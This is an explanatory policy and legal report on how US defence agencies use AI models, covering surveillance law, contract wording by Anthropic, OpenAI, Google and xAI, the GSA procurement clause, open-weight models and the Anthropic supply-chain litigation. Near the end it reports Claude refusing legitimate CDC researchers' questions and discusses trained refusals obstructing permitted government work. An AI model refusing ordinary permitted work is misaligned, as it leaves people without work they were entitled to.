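Policies can also fail without anyone changing them. The last row refers to six tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October 2026, of officials responsible for 10 of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had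 taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about them had filled three of its 10 posts.

### Surveillance with purchased data

US law strictly limits some kinds of surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. The justices reasoned that such records reveal a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations.

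An agency can often buy similar information:

1. A weather app or game records where a phone goes.
2. The app's owner passes the locations to a data broker, usually with an advertising number instead of the user's name.
3. The agency buys the broker's data, as an advertiser could.
4. The phone spends its nights at one address and its working days at another, which is usually enough to identify its owner.

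*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying phone location data, told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't believe the decision required a warrant for buying commercial data. The agency had chosen to keep the American data separate and to require special permission to search it. Staff had received that permission five times in two and a half years. The Pentagon's intelligence rules similarly treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available".

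Supporters of these purchases argue that it would be strange to bar American agencies from buying what a foreign spy service can buy. Opponents reply that the *Carpenter* judges worried about what the records reveal, and a location history reveals the same things no matter who sells it. Courts may eventually agree with the opponents, but until then an agency's lawyers can approve the purchase in good faith.

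Language models make the argument more urgent because analysts' time no longer limits how many people an agency can profile. Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones. If an analyst needs 10 minutes to write a profile of each owner, the work takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. A thousand copies of a model, each taking one minute per profile, would finish in about 17 hours. Doing a step faster doesn't make it illegal, so critics say that AI could allow mass surveillance without any change in the rules. Anthropic made this argument in its dispute with the Department.

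In January 2022, before chatbots became popular, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned that commercial data could identify everyone who attended a protest. Collecting those names *because* of the protest would raise serious First Amendment problems, and the Privacy Act restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But an agency collecting data for another purpose, such as looking for foreign spies, could end up with the same names.

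The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

### Rules outside the United States

Governments elsewhere have mostly exempted their armed forces from broad AI laws. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a supplier that sells the same reduced-constraint model to an army and a police force has to make the police version comply.

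The Council of Europe's AI convention, which countries outside Europe can also join, excludes national defence. Members don't have to apply it to national security activities either, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation. A European intelligence agency exempt from the AI Act could lose a similar case over its use of a language model.

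Britain's Ministry of Defence has detailed rules in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which tells defence staff how to apply the ministry's AI ethics principles throughout a project and makes named senior officers responsible for this. It is an internal policy, so ministers can change it without asking Parliament. British policy on weapons requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three such phrases among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law of armed conflict. Unlike the United States, Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it is bound by treaty to conduct weapons reviews.

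China has also joined the protocol, but has published little about how its forces control their AI. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that only the army uses. At the UN in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But their definition covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once they had started, so it excluded any drone with an off switch. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

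On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing a common rule on autonomous weapons. The rule is still some way off, so the decision changes nothing for a deployment that someone has to approve now. Experts have two years to draw up a text, The Science Diplomat reported, but governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

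### The US defence bill

Congress could turn some American policies into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. In April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that lawmakers were far from agreeing on limits. By mid-June, the armed services committees of both chambers had included some limits in their drafts of the 2027 bill.

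Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would write the directive's review process into statute. The version also tries to explain what human judgement involves. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. An official could no longer remove these requirements by reissuing a directive.

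The same draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would restore part of the 2024 framework's protections in a stronger legal form. The draft doesn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills. It would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

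The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update Directive 3000.09 itself. But it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The article describes lawmakers' concern about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. The directive doesn't currently cover a model that ranks houses, and the extension would help close that gap. For language models, the extension could matter more than any of the Senate's rules about weapons.

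The choice between "or" and "and" can have a similar effect. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The directive's definition requires it to select *and* engage them. Under the bill, a weapon system that only identifies targets by itself would count as autonomous, even if a person decides when to fire.

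A definition can't ensure that the person has time to think. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons because an operator with less time may approve whatever the machine outputs. Five seconds is enough time to notice that the wrong building is on the screen, but not to check a transcript.

None of this was law by early December. Negotiators were still working on a combined bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to use their majorities, though what they will do about AI is unclear. An approver can use the drafts as a guide to what may become compulsory.

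### Two requests that test whether the law is enough

A commander believes a village supports the insurgents and wants to bomb its market to frighten the villagers into changing sides. He asks a model when the market is busiest. The law completely forbids this attack because it deliberately targets civilians. No urgent need excuses it, and nobody in the Department can waive the rule. A supplier's ban on helping with such an attack would not make the attack any more illegal.

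The supplier's ban could still make the attack less likely. The law relies on people who know what is happening, but the commander may ask the model only for the market's opening hours, without saying why he wants them. If he does explain his purpose, a model that refuses hinders him immediately, while any prosecution would come after the bombing. The institutions meant to notice such cases have also weakened. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians, but its inspector general found in May 2026 that the wider programme had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times. An "any lawful use" clause gives the commander no right to help with a war crime, so the supplier can agree to the clause and still train the model to refuse such requests.

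In the second case, an agency is looking for foreign spies around a naval base. It buys a year of phone location data for the whole nearby city and asks a model to describe each phone owner's home, job, place of worship, medical visits and friends, then to rank everyone by how suspicious they look. Nearly all of them are Americans who have done nothing wrong.

On the government's reading of *Carpenter*, the agency needs no warrant. It has a foreign intelligence purpose, it bought the data openly, and its lawyers can approve the search under internal rules. A court might eventually disagree, but someone would first have to find out about the profiles and show that they had been harmed. Many people would object strongly if they knew, and 219 members of the House voted to ban such purchases. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would forbid the project, but an "any lawful use" clause would override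 it.

The law is therefore enough to rule out the bombing, as long as somebody enforces it, but not the city project. An agency or supplier that wants to rule out the city project has to forbid it in the contract, with wording that covers the analysis of data the government has bought.

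## Writing the limits into a contract

To rule out the city project, a contract has to cover data the government has bought, and the supplier needs a way to check whether the agency complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed agreements with the Department of Defense on very different terms.

Much of the wording is secret. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement for classified networks, and reporters have quoted parts of Google's. Public knowledge of xAI's agreement comes mainly from anonymous sources. Even Congress lacked the full terms in July, when Senator Warren (2026) asked the Department whether all eight companies in the May agreements had accepted the same terms.

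### What each supplier permits

Anthropic's terms prohibit some uses by default, including for government customers, unless Anthropic agrees to an exception. Its exception for foreign intelligence analysis would cover the analyst's intercepted call but not domestic surveillance. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that by February 2026 the company's talks with the Department were about two "hard limits", on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Warren writes that the Department had previously agreed to both limits. It now wanted them removed, and it excluded Anthropic when the company refused.

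OpenAI's agreement of 27 February lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says these exceptions protect the company's three "red lines" on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the published contract wording is narrower than the red lines. The red line on weapons rules out any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, while the contract rules this out only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and even then only if the system would be directing the weapon independently. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, this exception may forbid very little that the directive allows.

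The Department could also rewrite its policies. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published extract supports this for one document, because it dates the directive 25 January 2023. However, that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons, and the words "Department policy" have no date. If a revised directive relaxed human control, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version applies.

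The February wording on surveillance protected Americans' "private information" from "unconstrained monitoring". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* points out that this would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers available. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. This should prevent the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying phone location data in 2021, from using the model under the current contract.

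The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that an agency can call incidental. An agency that profiles a whole city to find a few spies could argue that it is tracking spies and that the residents' data is incidental. That argument would be weak, because an agency that uses a model to profile every resident is tracking each of them on purpose. The argument would be stronger if the agency searched the data for one foreign suspect and the results also included his neighbours' movements. Warren asked the Department whether its contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

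Google amended its contract in late April 2026 to allow use for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contract includes a statement that Google's system "should not" serve two purposes, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the statement would allow domestic mass surveillance with such oversight and control. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

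xAI seems to have been the first of the four to accept the Pentagon's terms for classified work, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Nothing public suggests that its agreement prohibits any lawful use.

The city project would therefore break Anthropic's terms and, since March, very probably OpenAI's. On the government's reading of the law, it could go ahead with Google's or xAI's model.

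### Why "should not" binds less than "shall not"

"Shall not" creates a duty, and a party that breaches it can face a legal remedy, whereas "should not" states an expectation. Federal procurement rules have long treated "shall" as a command and defined "should" as a course to follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. Those definitions don't automatically govern every Pentagon agreement, but a court would probably draw the same distinction, especially in a contract that also denies the supplier a veto.

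Suppose the Department profiled the city with Gemini and Google complained. The Department could reply that it had considered the "should not" and found the project appropriate. Under a "shall not", it would have to make the much harder argument that the project wasn't surveillance.

Google's contract also includes the phrase "is not intended for", which is even weaker because using a system in a way that was not intended does not break a promise.

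Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that Google's wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee something about mass domestic surveillance, but that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and other parts might undermine the guarantee.

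A binding verb such as "will not" achieves little if the rest of the sentence is weak. OpenAI's exception for autonomous weapons uses "will not", but only for cases where some other rule already requires human control. The Department has mostly promised to follow its own rules, and OpenAI gains the right to complain if it doesn't.

### Filters and trained behaviour

OpenAI relies less on the contract's wording than on its control of the technology. It says it has full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs with the model. These include classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests or answers), which OpenAI can update. The company also says it isn't supplying models without safety training, and that it rejected a draft in which the Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates".

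The agreement covers only cloud deployment, in which the model runs in a data centre. It excludes "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so the agreement can't lead to one. This is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still rank targets and send the list to a weapon over a network. The cloud rule doesn't prevent that, so any safeguard would have to come from the filters and the rest of the contract. The rule also restricts the Department little at present, because models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside a drone, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

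Google has agreed to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. A commander might prefer Google's agreement because he could get a filter changed when it blocks an urgent, lawful task. The reported wording covers settings and filters but not retraining, so a refusal that Gemini learned in training might remain.

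Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI both removed some model-level restrictions when they joined GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for unclassified work. He doesn't specify which ones. OpenAI accepted the same "all lawful uses" clause for the portal but offered the ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails.

### The federal procurement clause

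The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, tried to settle this for all its AI contracts. In March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause numbered GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But the supplier would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights.

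Under the draft, a supplier would have had to remove a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept a refusal it had trained into the model for the same reason. A supplier that wanted to keep its limits would therefore have had an incentive to train them into the model, where it is hardest to make an exception for one legitimate task. An analyst could then have ended up with a model that refused more legitimate work, even though the contract allowed it.

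Other parts of the draft would have made misuse harder for a supplier to notice. Under an "eyes off" rule, the supplier's staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The clause would also have overridden supplier terms that the government had already accepted, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. But for a particular order, the agency and supplier could have agreed to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals, including to narrow its terms.

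Industry objected, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. The revision dropped the licence for any lawful purpose, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) notes that the revision limited the new licence to the contract's purposes and scope.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply immediately, and formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly. It still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*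 (2026).

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government can suspend use of a model at any time, and that the contractor must report a material weakening of its safeguards within seven days. It doesn't mention the ban on refusals from March, so a contracting officer should check the final text before relying on that ban.

The final clause also requires reasonable efforts to make a model accurate and objective. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks this leaves an official "a little bit of room" to force a supplier to act, though less than the earlier drafts did.

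### Finding a breach and acting on it

A supplier can enforce a limit only if it knows what the customer is doing. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

OpenAI's solution is to involve its own staff. Its agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to help the government use the system, and for cleared safety researchers to be "in the loop". The contract documents that Biddle obtained allow the Department to place the engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

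These engineers will see far more than anyone at OpenAI's offices. But their job is to make the system useful to the same officers whose misuse they would have to report, and secrecy rules may stop them from describing a problem to colleagues without clearance. The safety researchers are better placed to object, if they can see enough. OpenAI hasn't explained whether having these researchers "in the loop" means they can stop a request or only study it afterwards, and the Department redacted the contract's whole section on oversight.

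A supplier that does discover a breach has several options:

- *Complain.* The supplier can ask the contracting officer to stop the use. This is quick and may be enough if a junior user ignored the rules, but not if his superiors approved the use.
- *Block the use.* A supplier that controls the filters can do this immediately, without going to court. OpenAI says it can. Google could try, but the government could ask it to reverse the change if the use was lawful.
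- *End the contract.* OpenAI says it could do this if the government violated the terms. It would also take the model away from the analyst, who has done nothing wrong, so the threat is credible only for serious breaches. It may not work quickly either. GSA's standard commercial terms, for instance, have long required a supplier to keep performing while it pursues a dispute.
- *Sue.* A company can usually claim money from the US government for a broken contract, but it can rarely get a court to order the government to keep its promise. The people under surveillance suffer most of the harm, so the supplier may have little financial loss to claim for.

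Most of these options are too weak or too drastic. The parties could agree on something in between, such as a right to suspend one use while the rest of the service continues, and a deadline for a named official to explain what happened. OpenAI's published extracts contain no such arrangement.

If the Department does something lawful that its contract with Google says it "should not" do, Google probably has no breach to act on.

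### What employees objected to

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to oppose the classified deal, arguing that rejecting it was the only way to prevent misuse. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures had since reached about a thousand, and that some staff were worried about uses they couldn't see or verify. His colleague Alex Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, complained publicly that Google couldn't veto uses, had promised to modify its filters and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

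Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It told Axios that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The contract uses nearly the same wording, so the statement doesn't address Turner's complaint that the wording isn't binding.

Google has been more willing to turn down a project than to restrict one. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records showed that it left after an ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware.

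The protests at OpenAI had a clearer result. Employees objected to the February agreement, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted to staff that the company had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and the new surveillance wording came three days after the original deal.

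Employees were only partly responsible for this, because the Pentagon also wanted to show that it did not intend to spy on Americans. Not everyone at OpenAI opposed military work. Before the company joined GenAI.mil, some employees had argued that staying out would give xAI's Grok an advantage.

Google's staff were in a weaker position. The DeepMind researcher said many of them didn't know about the deal because management never announced it clearly. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise, and that layoffs across the industry had reduced workers' influence.

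### Models that need no supplier's consent

A government can avoid these negotiations by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The government can run the model on its own computers and fine-tune it to refuse fewer requests. The developer has no filters to control, no logs to read and no account to suspend, so the licence is its only means of limiting how the government uses the model.

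Fortune (2024) reports that Meta at first prohibited military use of its Llama models but was pursuing such work by November 2024. Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. At about the same time, Scale AI, one of those contractors, released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Defense Department policy. Scale AI trained it to answer questions about military operations that public models often decline.

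Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that a group including researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from an older Llama model. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and broke its rules, but it could do little else because the researchers already had the model. The ban had restrained the American contractors, who had reason to respect a licence, but it failed to stop the users it was most obviously aimed at.

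DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model under a licence that doesn't restrict military use. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. The presentation is evidence of interest, but it doesn't establish that the vehicle works well or that the army relies on it.

An open model can also undo the limits its developer negotiates elsewhere. EdgeRunner used an open-weight OpenAI model to build the military model that answers more of the veterans' questions. OpenAI's promises about cloud deployment and safety training apply to the models it supplies under its Pentagon agreement, not to a copy that another company has downloaded and altered.

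The Pentagon is bringing open models onto its classified networks. Two of the companies in the May agreements, Nvidia and Reflection, develop them, although Reflection had not released a model when it signed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that open models improve safety and security, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. He is right that a buyer can inspect and test such a model without the supplier's permission, but the buyer can also remove the model's refusals without the supplier knowing, which leaves no outside company in a position to object.

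The law applies to every arrangement in the table below, which compares who controls the other layers.

| Arrangement | Permitted uses | Filters | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exceptions | Anthropic, in agreement with each agency | Anthropic, where it runs the service | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Government, within the law and the agreed exceptions | OpenAI | OpenAI |
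| Google, April 2026 | Government, within the law | Google, but it must help make changes the government requests | Google |
| xAI, 2026 | Government, within the law, as far as is known | Not public | xAI, which has removed some restrictions |
| GSA's March draft, never in force | Government, within the law | Supplier, but not to enforce its own policies | Supplier, with no duty to retrain |
| GSA's final clause | Set by each contract, which overrides the supplier's commercial terms | Supplier, which must report weaker safeguards | Supplier, which must report weaker safeguards |
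| Open-weight model | Government, within a licence that the developer can hardly enforce | Government | Government |

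## When a supplier refuses to remove its limits

A government can use an open-weight model without anyone's consent, but in early 2026 the Department of Defense depended on Claude, which it could use only on terms Anthropic accepted. Claude was then the only leading model cleared for the Department's classified networks, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job*, and Anthropic refused to remove two limits on its use. A government in this position can buy from another supplier, bar the first one from government systems, punish it more widely, or force it to comply. The Department did or threatened all of these, and two federal courts reached very different conclusions about its actions.

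### Two limits and a deadline

The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a usage policy much looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

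In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the law lags behind AI and warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

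Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

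Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that already relied on it six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that did business with the US military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

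The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close".

### Whether the Defense Production Act could force retraining

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards defence. He can require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of its other work, if he finds the company capable of it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so neither court had to decide how far these powers reach. The answer probably depends on what the government orders:

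- *Keep supplying the same model.* This is closest to what the Act is for. Anthropic already provided Claude Gov, so it could hardly say that it was unable to.
- *Supply the same model without the two bans.* No engineer would have to change anything, because the bans were in the contract. But regulations under the Act let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that the bans were regular terms. The government could answer that Anthropic had already rewritten its terms for the Department and was offering to do so again.
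- *Retrain the model.* The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could say that it has never sold a Claude trained for autonomous killing. The government could answer that training models is Anthropic's business, and that it already trains special ones for national security customers.

In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which are far from its usual products. But GM was already preparing to make them with a partner, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a company objected to the product itself.

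Anthropic could also argue that an order to train different values into Claude would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the judge never ruled on the argument.

The government therefore has a good case for requiring continued supply, an arguable one for requiring the supplier to drop its contractual bans, and a much weaker one for requiring it to retrain the model. Even a valid order to retrain might not produce a useful model, because a judge cannot tell whether reluctant engineers did their best to make it reliable in combat. Compliance is easier to check when the order is for goods, such as 1,000 ventilators from a factory.

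### Two statutes with different definitions

The Department designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March. Both let it exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems, and both require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue there and in California at the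 same time.

### The California judgment

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She left the Department free to stop using Claude and move to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin didn't believe this. During the two years Anthropic's limits had been in place, the Department had vetted the company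 for 18 months, given it a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers.

The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Department has deployed it. Changing Claude means training a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government stopped defending the claim about remote control and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that many IT suppliers could do that.

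Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage or subversion, so Anthropic didn't meet the definition in the 2010 law. Hegseth had also skipped a required step, since none of the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees discussed the less intrusive measures he had considered. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

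She thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger, and officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Hegseth's statements are weaker evidence than she suggests, because a product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, and dependence is most dangerous in that situation. Michael's continued attempts to sign a contract with a company suspected of sabotage are harder to explain.

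### How training became "manipulation"

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Department's supply of AI during a war, as the case record for the D.C. Circuit shows. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

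1. The 2018 law covers a risk from any person, so the supplier need not be an adversary.
2. To "manipulate" something can mean simply to arrange, operate or control it skilfully. To "deny" something can mean to decline to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive.
3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. It therefore manipulates the product so as to deny some of its functions.
4. The Department will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each of them by training.
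5. Anthropic was willing to enforce its contractual limits in this way, so the Department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail when it was needed.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, traces the definitions in the second step. In the fourth step, the judges answered Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch". They wrote that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were "noble", but held that the law is concerned with what the company does, not why.

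This reading applies far beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, which kept control of its filters and safety training, would seem to meet the definition too. Suppliers must then rely on the rest of the statute for protection, mainly the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The judges didn't demand much under that requirement, accepting that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

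The D.C. Circuit's decision also gives suppliers a reason not to train their limits into the model, because a trained limit now exposes them to exclusion. The General Services Administration's draft clause from March would have rewarded suppliers for training their limits in.

### The refusals behind the decision

The judges had two pieces of evidence that Claude might fail the Department. One was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin writes that in 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy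 with the result.

The incident is good evidence that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work. It offers little evidence about Claude Gov, because Anthropic had trained that model to refuse less, and it did not involve autonomous weapons or surveillance.

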